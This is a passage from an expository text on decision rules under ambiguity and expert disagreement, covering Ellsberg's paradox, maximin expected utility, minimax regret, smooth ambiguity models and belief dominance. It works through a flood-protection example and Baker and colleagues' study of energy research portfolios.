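| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often prefer "red" in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second. Both times they choose the bet with known odds, which are one in three for "red" and two in three for "black or yellow". But within each pair, a yellow ball pays the same on both bets, so under the sure-thing principle the yellow payoff should not affect the choice. Without the yellow payoffs the two pairs are identical, so anyone who prefers "red" to "black" should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

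Ellsberg explained the pattern by *ambiguity*, a quality of the information behind a probability. Ambiguity depends on how much information there is, how reliable it is and how consistent it is. It is high when people's expectations differ widely, as A's and B's do. A person can judge two events equally likely and still have much more confidence in one of the estimates. Savage complained that his theory had no way to express this difference between "sure" and "unsure" probabilities.

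Some people who broke the principle corrected themselves when they saw the conflict. Others, including Savage when last asked, thought it over and kept their choices. Their decision to do so is evidence that the principle is less obvious than it looks, though they may have been mistaken even after careful thought.

One argument against avoiding unknown odds is that a coin toss can replace them with known ones. Someone who must bet on the urn with the unknown ratio of red to black can toss a fair coin to pick the colour, which gives exactly a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. The usual reply is that once the coin has landed, the person is betting on one colour and faces the same ambiguity as before. The coin would also not help the owner facing a possible flood much, because no option does as well in a flood as doing nothing does without one.

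### Maximin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave this kind of caution an exact form. For each option, the assistant finds the belief in the set under which the option does worst:

score of an option = lowest expected utility over all beliefs in the set.

*Maximin expected utility* then recommends the option with the highest score. For the owner in the flood example, the scores are 50 for doing nothing, 65 for raising the floor, 70 for the wall and 52.5 for the pump system, so it recommends the wall.

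The assistant only has to check 10% and 50%, because each option's expected utility plotted against the flood probability is a straight line, and a straight line is lowest at one end of any range. With more states or more experts, the assistant only has to check each expert's own belief, because every other belief in the set is a mixture of those.

Maximin expected utility is easy to confuse with Wald's older maximin rule, which ranks options by their worst *outcome* and uses no probabilities. All four of Ellsberg's bets can pay nothing, so Wald's rule ranks them equally. Maximin expected utility values "red" at $33 and "black" at $0, since there may be no black balls. It values "red or yellow" at $33 and "black or yellow" at $67. It therefore favors "red" in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second, which matches the choices people make.

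In the flood example, both rules recommend building the wall, whose worst outcome of 70 is the highest among the four options. If B had said 30%, maximin expected utility would recommend raising the floor, which would then have an expected utility of at least 75, while the older rule would still recommend the wall. Anderson and Zachary (2022) show in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that the two rules coincide when the set contains every possible probability distribution.

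Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule weakens the *independence axiom*, which is related to the sure-thing principle. Under independence, if someone prefers one option to another, mixing both with the same third option, say by a coin toss, can't reverse the preference. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls, and between 40% and 60% are red. A bet that pays $100 on red has an expected value of at least $40, and so does the same bet on black. Tossing a coin to choose between the bets has an expected value of $50 whatever the share of red, so the rule ranks the toss above either bet. Under independence, a toss between two equally good bets can't be better than either.

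Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when the third option has the same utility in every state, as the wall does, which they call *certainty-independence*. They add *uncertainty aversion*, which says that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. With a few standard conditions, these axioms hold exactly when a person judges each option by its lowest expected utility over some set of beliefs and chooses the option for which this is highest.

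Under the theorem, the person's choices determine that set, and the axioms don't require it to contain the experts' beliefs. An owner could accept all the axioms and still use a range of 25% to 35% after hearing A and B, which would lead them to raise the floor.

If the set runs from 10% to 50%, the recommendation depends almost entirely on B's estimate. Doing nothing and raising the floor both do worst at B's 50%, and the wall does equally well at any probability, so it makes no difference whether A says 10% or 1%. If A is right, the wall leaves the owner 20 points worse off than doing nothing. In *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, a review of models that combine the climate and the economy, Cai (2025) calls decisions made this way "often too conservative".

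An assistant can moderate the rule by limiting the weight each expert can receive. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, analyses a rule that judges each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of expert weights. If B's weight can range from 30% to 70%, the flood probability lies between 22% and 38%, and the rule favours raising the floor. It favours the wall once B's maximum weight passes 75%.

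### Minimax regret

*Minimax regret* compares each option with what the owner could have achieved under the same belief:

regret of an option under a belief = expected utility of the best option − expected utility of this option.

The assistant finds each option's largest regret over the set and recommends the option for which it is smallest.

| Option | Lowest expected utility | Regret if A is right | Regret if B is right | Largest regret |
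|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Raise the ground floor | 65 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Build a wall | 70 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Install a pump system | 52.5 | 37.5 | 7.5 | 37.5 |

Raising the floor is never more than five points short of the best option, so minimax regret recommends it.

To find an option's largest regret, we again need to check only the ends of the range. The best option's expected utility is the highest of four straight lines, so its curve can only bend upwards. An option's regret is that curve minus the option's own straight line, so it also bends only upwards and is highest at one end of any range. The floor's regret, for example, falls from 5 at 10% to zero between 20% and 40%, then rises to 5 again at 50%.

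The linear pool also favors raising the floor, and it often agrees with minimax regret in this example. If A's estimate stays at 10%, minimax regret favors doing nothing when B's estimate is below 30%, raising the floor between 30% and 80%, and building the wall above 80%. The thresholds for the equal-weight linear pool are 30% and 70%. Those for maximin expected utility are much lower, at 20% and 40%, because A's estimate has no effect on it.

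*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) instead compares each option with the one that turns out best in each state. For the owner, that is the pump system in a flood and doing nothing otherwise. The assistant then averages these shortfalls under each belief. The largest averages are 37.5 for doing nothing, 22.5 for raising the floor, 27.5 for the wall and 45 for the pump system. Raising the floor is still the best choice, though by a smaller margin.

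Halpern and Leung use an example in which the rules disagree. A delivery robot has dropped a box of 1,000 cupcakes, and either one or ten have broken. The client will accept one broken cupcake but not ten.

| Option | One broken | Ten broken |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 |
| Go back for new cupcakes | 0 | 0 |
| Open the box and check | 5,001 | −4,999 |

If the two cases are equally likely, checking has the highest expected utility. If the probability shifts by one percentage point, the best option becomes continuing or going back, depending on the direction of the shift. With no information about the odds, someone using maximin goes back, and someone using minimax regret checks. Halpern and Leung take the sensitivity to one percentage point as a reason to doubt any single probability. But an expected-utility maximizer who is wrong by one point loses only about 100 or 200 units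 when 10,000 are at stake. Their argument is strong only if the probability could be wrong by much more.

Minimax regret doesn't count losses that no option could have prevented, which gives it a clear advantage over judging options by their lowest expected utility. Suppose one scenario is a disaster in which every option does badly. Anderson and Zachary point out that a worst-case rule will then choose whichever option does slightly better in the disaster, even if it does much worse in every other scenario.

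Another test used random problems with three options, two equally likely scenarios, and costs drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Choosing the option with the lowest worst-case cost led to an average cost of 0.343, and choosing the one with the smallest maximum regret led to 0.329. The best possible average was 0.325, from choosing the option with the lowest average cost. Minimax regret ignores probabilities, which added very little to the average cost when the scenarios were equally likely but could add much more if one were much likelier than the other.

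### When an extra option changes the advice

Minimax regret violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, an axiom that maximin expected utility satisfies. Under this axiom, adding an option may change the choice only if the new option is chosen.

Suppose an insurer offers the flood owner an expensive policy that would replace a flooded building with a new one. Its utility is 50 without a flood and 125 with one, because the owner would rather have a new building than the old one dry. The policy's expected utility is 57.5 if A is right and 87.5 if B is right. It is now the best option under B's belief, so every other option's regret under that belief rises by 17.5.

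| Option | Largest regret without the policy | Largest regret with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 | 37.5 |
| Raise the ground floor | 5 | 22.5 |
| Build a wall | 20 | 20 |
| Install a pump system | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Buy the policy | – | 32.5 |

The advice changes from raising the floor to building the wall, even though the owner doesn't buy the policy and the floor, the wall and the river are the same as before. Under maximin expected utility, the advice would be to build the wall whether or not the policy is available. Under the linear pool, it would be to raise the floor in both cases, since at a 30% chance of flooding the raised floor is worth 75 and the policy 72.5.

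Removing an option can also change how someone ranks the others. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives a case in which a player is indifferent between three moves, but strictly prefers one of the remaining two when the third is unavailable. No fixed ranking of the moves can describe this player's preferences.

Anderson and Zachary warn that firms can exploit this when a planner chooses between their projects by minimax regret. In the flood example, a wall builder could win the job by telling the assistant about the insurance policy. An assistant that searches the web for options would also give different advice depending on which ones it found.

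Supporters of minimax regret can reply that the policy is relevant, since it increases what the owner stands to lose by acting on A's belief if B is right. They can also point to a weaker axiom, which Anderson and Zachary take from the economist Jörg Stoye and which the hindsight version of minimax regret satisfies. It says that if, in every state, some existing option is at least as good as a new one, adding the new option cannot change the choice unless the new option is chosen. The axiom doesn't apply to the policy, because the policy is worth 125 in a flood and no existing option is worth as much.

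However, minimax regret keeps the sure-thing principle for choices between two options. If both options pay the same in some state, changing that payment equally for both leaves the difference between them unchanged, and regret depends only on that difference. So minimax regret cannot explain Ellsberg's bets, as Ellsberg noted. If only the two bets in a pair are available and any mix of black and yellow is possible, it ranks the two bets equally in both pairs. An owner who wants to avoid unknown odds for their own sake needs a rule like maximin expected utility. An owner who mainly wants to avoid a large mistake whichever expert is right can use regret, provided somebody fixes the list of options in advance.

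### Rules between the average and the worst case

An owner may want some protection against B being right without acting as if B certainly is. One approach, which extends an idea of the economist Leonid Hurwicz to expected utilities, is to mix the best and worst cases:

score = α × lowest expected utility + (1 − α) × highest expected utility.

The number α, between 0 and 1, measures pessimism. Under the rule, the owner does nothing if α is below 0.25, raises the floor if it is between 0.25 and 0.75, and builds the wall if it is above 0.75. In this example, setting α to 0.5 gives the same scores as the equal-weight linear pool. Yang characterises a broader family of rules, in which an optimistic step chooses a set of expert weights and a pessimistic step then chooses the worst weights in that set.

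Ellsberg proposed mixing the worst case with a best estimate instead:

score = ρ × expected utility under the best estimate + (1 − ρ) × lowest expected utility.

Here ρ is the person's confidence in the estimate. If the owner's best estimate is the pooled 30%, raising the floor scores 65 + 10ρ and building the wall scores 70. The owner should therefore raise the floor if ρ is above one half and otherwise build the wall. It is fairly natural for the assistant to ask the owner how confident they are, though people may find it hard to put a number on their confidence.

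The *smooth ambiguity model* of the economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji considers all the beliefs instead of only the extremes. It gives each belief a weight μ and passes the expected utilities through a function φ before averaging them:

score = μ(A) × φ(expected utility under A) + μ(B) × φ(expected utility under B).

If φ is a straight line, this is the linear pool. If φ flattens out as expected utility rises, a loss under one expert's belief counts for more than an equally large gain under the other's. One such function is φ(x) = −e^(−kx), where a larger k means more aversion to ambiguity. With equal weights and k = 0.05, raising the floor is as good as a sure utility of 72.6, which is better than the wall's 70. With k = 0.2, it is as good as a sure 68.4, so the wall is better. The preferred option changes at a k of about 0.12, and as k grows further the rule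 approaches maximin expected utility.

The smooth model responds gradually to changes in what either expert says. But it needs weights for the experts, and an assistant that kept their beliefs separate because it had no basis for weights still has no basis for setting them.

*Confidence-based choice*, which the philosopher and economist Brian Hill developed, makes the amount of caution depend on the stakes. The assistant starts with nested sets of beliefs. A narrow set might run from 25% to 35% and a wide one from 10% to 50%. The wider the set, the more confident the assistant can be that it contains the right probability. In one version of the rule,

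score = lowest expected utility over the set of beliefs that the stakes call for.

For a shed full of garden tools, the narrow set may be enough, and the rule favours raising the floor, which is worth at least 72.5 over that range. If people sleep on the ground floor, the owner may want the wide set, and the rule favours building the wall. By contrast, under maximin expected utility or minimax regret with a fixed set, multiplying every utility by ten would not change the advice. Joe Roussos, Richard Bradley and Roman Frigg have adapted the approach to decisions based on several scientific models, using the example of insurance pricing from hurricane models. Someone still has to choose the nested sets and decide how much confidence each level of stakes requires, and those judgements can determine the result.

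The regret rule also has a graded version. Halpern and Leung give each belief a weight between 0 and 1, with at least one belief at 1, and multiply each belief's expected regret by its weight before taking the largest. If B has a weight of 1 and A has 0.5, the hindsight regrets become 37.5 for doing nothing, 22.5 for raising the floor, 17.5 for the wall and 25 for the pump system, so the advice changes to the wall. With a single belief, the rule is the same as maximising expected utility.

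### Tests against trusting the estimate

Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021), in *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, compared robust rules with the common practice of estimating probabilities from data and treating the estimates as true. They used a classic economics problem in which a manager decides each month whether to maintain a bus or replace its engine. Maintenance costs more as mileage increases, and nobody knows exactly how far the bus will travel next month.

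Each robust plan is designed for the worst mileage distribution in a set, which contains every distribution that the data do not reject at a chosen confidence level. At level 0 the set contains only the estimate, and at level 1 it contains every distribution. When the true mileage followed the worst distribution in the 95% set, the plan based on the estimate alone did about 14% worse than it would have if the estimate had been correct. That plan still did better than the robust plans when the estimate was only moderately wrong. The robust plan for the 50% set did better once the truth was as bad as the worst distribution in the 20% set.

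They then varied the true distribution across a grid, drew 100 samples of 55 observations for each, and judged the plans by three standards. Trusting the estimate came last on worst-case performance, where the best confidence level was 0.36. On largest regret, it came second among the plans they ranked, and the best level was 0.1. It came first on average performance, with every true distribution counted equally.

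The ranking therefore depended on the standard, and an owner cannot use the simulation to choose a standard. Worst-case performance was best with a set of moderate size, so extreme caution can be counterproductive even when plans are judged by their worst case. Blesch and Eisenhauer also made the problem somewhat favourable to robust plans by raising the maintenance and replacement costs above the original estimates so that mileage would matter more. They studied uncertainty from limited data, so the results apply only loosely to two experts who disagree.

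*Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) measures how much accuracy is lost by using a robust rule when the quality of the evidence is unknown. Someone starts at 50% on a yes/no question and receives a series of signals, each of which might be anything from useless to perfectly reliable. The person chooses in advance how to turn signals into a probability, aiming to minimise the largest expected shortfall from an ideal observer who knows how reliable the signals are. The basic version measures this shortfall by squared error. After one positive signal, the best answer is 75%, halfway between the 50% justified by a useless signal and the 100% justified by a perfect one. A maximin rule would ignore the signal, because in its worst case all the signals are useless.

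With more signals, the robust learner eventually finds the truth, as long as the signals have some fixed reliability better than chance, but it learns much more slowly than the ideal observer. The ideal observer's error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−an), where n is the number of signals and a is a constant that depends on their reliability. The robust learner's error shrinks roughly like e^(−b√n), with a different constant b. The robust learner therefore needs four times as many signals to double the exponent, while the ideal observer needs at most about twice as many.

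The robust learner learns at the slower rate because it guards against nearly useless evidence. If the reliability took its least helpful value at each sample size, the robust learner's expected shortfall would never reach zero, but no other rule could guarantee a smaller one. An assistant that can look up an inspector's record on past buildings needs this protection less and can learn from the inspector's reports at the faster rate.

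## Belief dominance: keeping every option that no rival beats for all experts

The decision rules described so far differ on whether to choose the floor or the wall, but none selects the pump system. The wall is worth 70 whichever expert is right, while the pump is worth 52.5 if A is right and 62.5 if B is. An assistant can therefore drop the pump before anyone picks a decision rule or decides how much to trust each expert.

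Baker and colleagues call this relation *belief dominance*. Write V(x, f) for the expected utility of option x under belief f. Option x belief-dominates option y over a set of beliefs if

V(x, f) ≥ V(y, f) for every belief f in the set, and V(x, f) > V(y, f) for at least one.

An option is *undominated* if no other option belief-dominates it. Raising the floor also dominates the pump, by 85 to 52.5 for A and by 65 to 62.5 for B. The other three options are undominated because A and B rank them in opposite orders. A puts doing nothing first and the wall last, and B does the reverse.

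Belief dominance rules out the pump even though it is the best of the four options in a flood, with a utility of 75 against the wall's 70. The pump has a higher expected utility than the wall only if the chance of a flood is above 80%, and neither expert thinks it is close to that. A weaker test, which drops an option only if a rival is at least as good in every state and better in one, would keep the pump.

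The idea comes from economists who dropped the standard axiom of *completeness*, which requires a person to rank any two options or be indifferent between them. Robert Aumann worked out a utility theory without it in 1962. In 1986, Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* removed it from a version of Savage's theory, so that a person prefers one option to another only if it is better under every belief in a set. In 2010, Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues used a similar relation to separate the preferences a person feels sure of from the choices they make because they have to choose something. Baker and colleagues' definition is closest to the relation Gilboa and colleagues used, but they use it to give advice rather than to describe how people choose.

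Bewley also assumed *inertia*, meaning that a person leaves the status quo only for an option they prefer to it. The owner's status quo is to do nothing, and A thinks every alternative is worse, so the owner would do nothing. If the owner had already signed a contract for the wall, they would build it, since B thinks every alternative to the wall is worse. Inertia gives a definite answer in both cases, but the answer depends on the status quo.

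### Mixtures of the experts' beliefs

An option's expected utility under a linear pool is the weighted average of its expected utilities under each expert's beliefs. So if an option is at least as good as a rival under both A's and B's beliefs, it is at least as good under any weighting of them. Checking those two cases is therefore enough, and no linear pool of A and B can make the pump the best option.

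Listing each expert's favourite option would be less reliable than keeping the undominated set, which always contains the option that is best for a mixture of the experts' beliefs. Raising the floor, for example, is neither expert's favourite, but it is the best option for any flood probability between 20% and 40%. Baker and colleagues make the same criticism of ordinary sensitivity analysis, in which an analyst finds the best option for each belief in turn and can miss the one that is best for a mixture.

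The guarantee covers only mixtures of the experts' beliefs. Suppose that A and B have independent evidence and that only 2% of buildings in the district flood. Multiplicative pooling then gives an 84% chance of a flood and makes the pump the best option at 71, although it ranks below the wall under either expert's beliefs. Experts can also agree on a ranking for conflicting reasons. So an assistant needs to know something about the experts' evidence before it drops even an option they both reject.

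The dominance test is compatible with most decision rules. Baker and colleagues prove that maximin expected utility, minimax regret, the smooth ambiguity model and expected utility with averaged probabilities each have at least one optimal option in the undominated set. A dominated option can still tie for first place under a rule that depends only on extreme beliefs. Suppose a second builder offers a lower, cheaper wall with a utility of 60 in a flood and 80 otherwise. Its expected utility is 78 if A is right and 70 if B is. Each wall's lowest expected utility is 70, so maximin expected utility ranks them equally, even though the cheaper wall dominates the other.

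A new option can remove existing ones, but it can't bring back one that the assistant has already dropped. The insurance policy switched the minimax-regret advice from the floor to the wall, but under belief dominance it removes neither, because it dominates only the pump. The owner would have four options left instead of three.

### Undominated options that are never the best

An option can be undominated without being the best under any belief. Suppose the owner could also fit flood-proof doors, with a utility of 60 in a flood and 74 otherwise. If A is right, the doors are worth 72.6, which is more than the wall. If B is right, they are worth 67, which is more than the raised floor or doing nothing, so no single rival beats them under both beliefs. But at every flood probability between 10% and 50%, either the raised floor or the wall beats the doors. At 40%, for example, the doors are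 worth 68.4, while the raised floor and the wall are each worth 70.

Apart from ties, belief dominance is the same test as what decision theorists call *maximality*, which keeps an option unless a single rival is better under every belief. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) traces maximality to Aumann and credits the statistician Peter Walley with championing it. *E-admissibility*, which the philosopher Isaac Levi recommended, keeps an option only if it is the best under at least one belief in the set. The doors pass maximality but fail E-admissibility. Every E-admissible option is also maximal, and the two tests agree whenever there are only two options.

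Whether an option is E-admissible can depend on whether the set of beliefs includes mixtures of the experts' beliefs. If the assistant counted only A's 10% and B's 50%, raising the floor would not be E-admissible, since it is best under neither. If the assistant also counted every probability in between, it would be. The set of maximal options is the same in both cases.

The main argument for the stricter test is that a random choice between other options can beat an option that is never best. An owner who tossed a coin between the floor and the wall would have an expected utility of 77.5 if A is right and 67.5 if B is, more than the doors offer in either case. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives another example, in which a coin lands heads with a probability somewhere between 28% and 70%. One option pays 2.35 for certain, a second pays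 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. Choosing the second option with a 20% chance and the third with an 80% chance gives an expected payoff of 2.40 however the coin lands, so there seems little reason to accept 2.35. Yet maximin expected utility recommends the certain 2.35 from among the example's six options.

This argument depends on being able to randomise. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) points out that the options in health-economic models often can't be randomised, and few owners would want to choose at random for their building. The doors may also have advantages that the utilities leave out, such as being easy to remove, and an assistant that discards them loses the chance to find out. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) gives axioms that characterise each test, so neither is arbitrary. Maximality seems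 the safer first filter, because an assistant can always apply the stricter test, E-admissibility, later. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) recommends the same order for computing the E-admissible options.

An even looser test, *interval dominance*, drops an option only if its highest expected utility is below some rival's lowest. The pump fails this test too, since its highest is 62.5 and the wall's lowest is 70. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) applies the test to a language model's answers. Several adapters (small trained additions to the model) each assign a probability to every candidate answer. If one candidate's lowest probability is above every other's highest, the model gives that answer. Otherwise it presents all the candidates that remain. The test is quick because it needs only two numbers for each candidate, but it leaves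 longer lists than the other tests.

### The energy research study

Baker and colleagues tried belief dominance on a problem with many more options than the owner's. A government has to decide how much to spend on research into solar power, nuclear power, liquid biofuels, electricity from biomass ("bioelectricity"), and carbon capture and storage. Each can receive low, medium or high funding, which makes 3⁵ = 243 possible portfolios. High funding means $178.3 million a year for nuclear but only $16.9 million for bioelectricity.

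The beliefs come from three surveys of experts, by teams at Harvard, the University of Massachusetts Amherst (UMass) and FEEM, an Italian research foundation. Each team asked its experts how much different amounts of research would improve the technologies, then pooled their answers into one belief. The three beliefs therefore don't show any disagreement among the experts within each survey.

To compare the portfolios, the researchers drew 1,000 combinations of future costs and efficiencies. For each combination, GCAM, a model of the energy system and the climate, calculated the cost of limiting warming to about 2°C. The researchers averaged the 1,000 results, weighting each by the combination's probability under a given portfolio, as estimated from a survey. These probabilities depend on the portfolio because research changes them, whereas the owner's wall has no effect on the river. Finally,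 the researchers added four times the research budget to account for what else the money could have achieved.

The paper reports that 13 of the 243 portfolios are undominated, but its own cost figures support only ten. Under all three surveys, portfolio 6 costs more than portfolio 1, 7 costs more than 12, and 8 costs more than 2. Baker's (2022) slides, *Low carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust when models and experts disagree*, give the count as 10 out of 243.

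The other three are probably left over from an earlier version. *Finding Common Ground When Experts Disagree* (Baker, Bosetti and Salo, 2017) listed the same 13 portfolios but tested them against four beliefs, the fourth a blend of the three surveys. If the blend had been an exact weighted average, any portfolio dominated under the three surveys would have stayed dominated. But the researchers smoothed the blend with a fitted curve, which made portfolios 6, 7 and 8 look slightly better than their rivals. Portfolio 7's margin was $1 billion in a total of about $21 trillion.

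The table shows the ten that remain, with the paper's numbering. Costs are in billions of 2005 dollars, and lower is better. The funding column gives the levels for solar, nuclear, biofuels and carbon capture, in that order. Bioelectricity funding is high in every row. The last two columns are calculated from the three before them.

| Portfolio | Funding | Harvard | FEEM | UMass | Average | Largest regret |
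|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low, mid, mid, low | 22,671 | 25,442 | 15,142 | 21,085 | 2,695 |
| 2 | Low, mid, mid, mid | 21,806 | 24,434 | 15,213 | 20,484 | 1,687 |
| 3 | Mid, mid, mid, mid | 21,659 | 24,379 | 15,528 | 20,522 | 1,632 |
| 4 | Low, mid, high, mid | 21,654 | 24,188 | 15,720 | 20,521 | 1,441 |
| 5 | Mid, mid, high, mid | 21,513 | 24,163 | 16,162 | 20,613 | 1,416 |
| 9 | Mid, high, mid, mid | 21,741 | 24,548 | 15,509 | 20,599 | 1,801 |
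| 10 | Low, high, high, mid | 21,770 | 24,327 | 15,509 | 20,535 | 1,580 |
| 11 | Mid, high, high, mid | 21,588 | 24,345 | 15,813 | 20,582 | 1,598 |
| 12 | High, mid, low, high | 21,325 | 22,747 | 20,003 | 21,358 | 4,861 |
| 13 | High, high, low, high | 21,581 | 22,901 | 19,324 | 21,269 | 4,182 |

Portfolio 2 is the cheapest when the surveys are weighted equally. Minimax regret selects portfolio 5, whose largest regret is $1,416 billion, the amount by which it costs more than portfolio 12 under the FEEM survey. Maximin expected utility selects portfolio 12, because every portfolio in the table costs most under the FEEM survey and portfolio 12 is the cheapest under that survey. The rule selects B's favourite in the flood example for a similar reason. If the UMass survey is right, portfolio 12 costs almost $5 trillion more than portfolio 1.

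Most of that difference seems to come from biofuels. The two portfolios with low biofuels funding cost more than $19 trillion under the UMass survey, while the other eight cost about $15 trillion to $16 trillion. A government that wanted to resolve the disagreement could start by asking why the UMass experts expect so much from biofuels research.

Portfolio 4 comes second on both average cost and largest regret. It costs $36 billion more than portfolio 2 on average, and its largest regret is only $25 billion above portfolio 5's. A government undecided between the two standards might well want it, but an analyst who applied either rule and reported only the winner would leave it out. These margins are less than 0.2% of the totals, though, and the simulation is unlikely to be that precise. The researchers also had some doubts about how well their sample covered the efficiency of biofuels and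 carbon capture under the UMass survey.

Baker and colleagues also ranked their 13 portfolios under 5,150 different weightings of the three surveys. Portfolio 2 came first for the widest range of weightings, and portfolios 6 to 10 never came first. Three of those five are dominated, so only 9 and 10 are like the flood-proof doors, undominated but never the best. Flipping a coin between portfolios 2 and 4 has a lower expected cost than portfolio 10 under all three surveys, and flipping a coin between 2 and 3 has a lower expected cost than portfolio 9. Someone who insisted on E-admissibility would therefore discard both 9 and 10. But with equal weights portfolio 10 costs only 0.25% more than the cheapest portfolio, and it is in the top three for almost as many weightings as portfolio 2, so there is good reason to keep it if the government has some other reason to like it.

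### Core, borderline and exterior projects

People who can't agree on a whole portfolio may still agree on parts of it. Baker and colleagues sort the individual projects into three groups, a method they take from earlier work by Juuso Liesiö and others:

- *Core* projects are in every undominated portfolio.
- *Exterior* projects are in none of them.
- *Borderline* projects are in some but not all.

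High funding for bioelectricity is in the core, and low funding for nuclear is exterior. Both results hold for the full 13 portfolios as well as for the ten. Any portfolio that leaves out a core project is dominated, so the government can fund bioelectricity now while it continues to debate solar. The choice between medium and high nuclear funding is formally borderline, but medium funding is part of the best portfolio for 98% of the weightings.

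Core projects, those in every undominated portfolio, remain core when the set of beliefs shrinks. Suppose the government decides to ignore one of the three surveys. If a portfolio was dominated before, its rival was at least as good under all three surveys, and so is at least as good under the remaining two. The portfolio is still dominated unless the two now tie exactly, which is rare. Apart from such ties, the list of undominated portfolios cannot grow, so a project that was in all of them stays in all of them. Further research on the technologies should therefore concentrate on borderline projects, where it could change the decision.

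Adding an expert can undo these recommendations. If an expert C told the owner that the chance of a flood was 90%, the pump would be worth 72.5 under C's belief and the wall 70, so the pump would be undominated again. In the energy study, adding the fourth belief made three portfolios undominated again, though none of them changed the core. An assistant should therefore look for serious dissenters before it calls a measure robust, and it should say which experts it consulted.

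### Several models as well as several experts

The energy study used one model, GCAM, to turn the technology costs from all three surveys into costs for society. Baker and colleagues admit in the 2017 version that GCAM tends to favour nuclear power more than most such models, so the surveys' agreement on nuclear could have come from the model.

Kanyako, Baker and Anthoff (2023), in *Identifying low-carbon energy R&D portfolios*, included some of this uncertainty. They kept GCAM for the energy system but added the damage from climate change to the costs, estimating it with three models, DICE, FUND and PAGE. Combining the three surveys with the three damage models gave nine beliefs, and one portfolio dominated another only if it was at least as good under all nine.

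With a carbon tax that starts at $125 a ton, 16 of the 243 portfolios are undominated. All 16 include high funding for solar and bioelectricity. Nuclear funding now varies, and is low in four of the portfolios, medium in seven and high in five. Almost every weighting of the surveys favours high nuclear funding under DICE and medium funding under FUND and PAGE. The tax holds warming below 2.5°C, and in that range further warming does the most damage in DICE. FUND even shows net benefits there, from better harvests and lower heating bills, and PAGE assumes that adaptation prevents most of the economic harm. More research into nuclear power is therefore worth its high price only if something like DICE is right. By contrast, most of the disagreement about biofuels and carbon capture comes from the surveys.

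Solar was borderline with three beliefs and is in the core with nine, although more beliefs should make the core smaller. The theorem about core projects applies only when the options and the way of valuing them stay the same, and the problem changed between the two studies. The earlier study minimised the cost of meeting a fixed temperature target, and the later one minimised the combined cost of cutting emissions, climate damage and research under a tax.

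The amount of disagreement also depends on policy. The number of undominated portfolios rises from 16 to 37 with a tax of $50 a ton, and to 56 with no climate policy. Higher emissions cause more damage, so the damage models' estimates differ more. Four portfolios are undominated in all three cases.

Testing options against nine beliefs doesn't protect against an error that all nine share. The surveys date from 2008 to 2014, and later research cited by Kanyako and colleagues found that experts had systematically underestimated progress in solar power and overestimated progress in nuclear power. The study also left out wind power, which might have taken some of solar's place in the core.

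### Many options and no choice

The usual objection to belief dominance is that it leaves the difficult choice unmade. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) accepts that decisions should respect dominance, but calls the choice among undominated actions the "fundamentally hard part" of deciding under uncertainty. The owner has reason to agree, since the test removed only one of the four options, and few people would have chosen that one anyway.

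Baker and colleagues reply that no decision rule has won general agreement, so an analyst who reports a single winner has made a contestable choice on everyone's behalf. A list of undominated portfolios leaves that choice to the people responsible for it, who can consider factors the model omits. They can choose portfolio 1, which costs $47 million a year, if money is short, or a portfolio that funds nuclear power at the medium level if nuclear power is controversial. Baker and colleagues also concede that if beliefs differ enough, every project could be borderline, and the analysis would then provide little useful information.

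The reply is convincing for the energy study, where the test cut 243 portfolios to ten, all of which share one project. It is much weaker for the owner, who wants to know whether to call a builder. Belief dominance is most useful when there are many options and few beliefs, and when the people deciding have their own further reasons for preferring some options to others.

Attempts to choose a single portfolio from the list have not worked especially well. In the 2017 version, Baker and colleagues suggested giving each technology the funding level it receives most often among the undominated portfolios. This produced portfolio 8 in the later paper's numbering, which portfolio 2 beats under all three surveys. Among the ten that remain, the same method ends in a tie between portfolios 2, 3, 4 and 5. The method also weights every surviving portfolio equally, however narrowly it survived.

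In a draft of their study that has the same title as Baker's slides, Kanyako and colleagues instead scored the 16 portfolios under each of the nine beliefs, from 0 for the most expensive to 1 for the cheapest, and highlighted the eight that never scored below 0.7. This is a sensible way to find compromises, but it amounts to setting a limit on regret, which is the kind of decision rule that belief dominance was supposed to make unnecessary.

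Choosing freely from the undominated options can also go wrong when there are several decisions. In the flood contract example from the discussion of pooling, buying one contract for 45 cents is undominated because B expects to gain 5 cents, and selling one for 15 cents is undominated because A expects to gain 5 cents. Together, the two trades lose 30 cents whatever happens. The remedy is to treat them as one portfolio, because making no trade dominates that portfolio.

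That is harder when the decisions come at different times. Baker's slides summarise a result from work with Tommi Ekholm. If a plan is undominated at the start, each later step is still undominated when the time comes to take it. But a later step can look undominated then without belonging to any plan that was undominated at the start. An owner who returns to the assistant every year could therefore make a series of choices that each seem defensible but together form a plan that both experts would have rejected.

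## Robust decision making: testing plans against many futures

The rules so far rank or filter an existing list of options. In *robust decision making*, which researchers at RAND developed around 2000, analysts put much of their effort into improving that list. They take a plan, look for the conditions under which it fails, change it and test it again. They use probabilities only late in the process, if at all.

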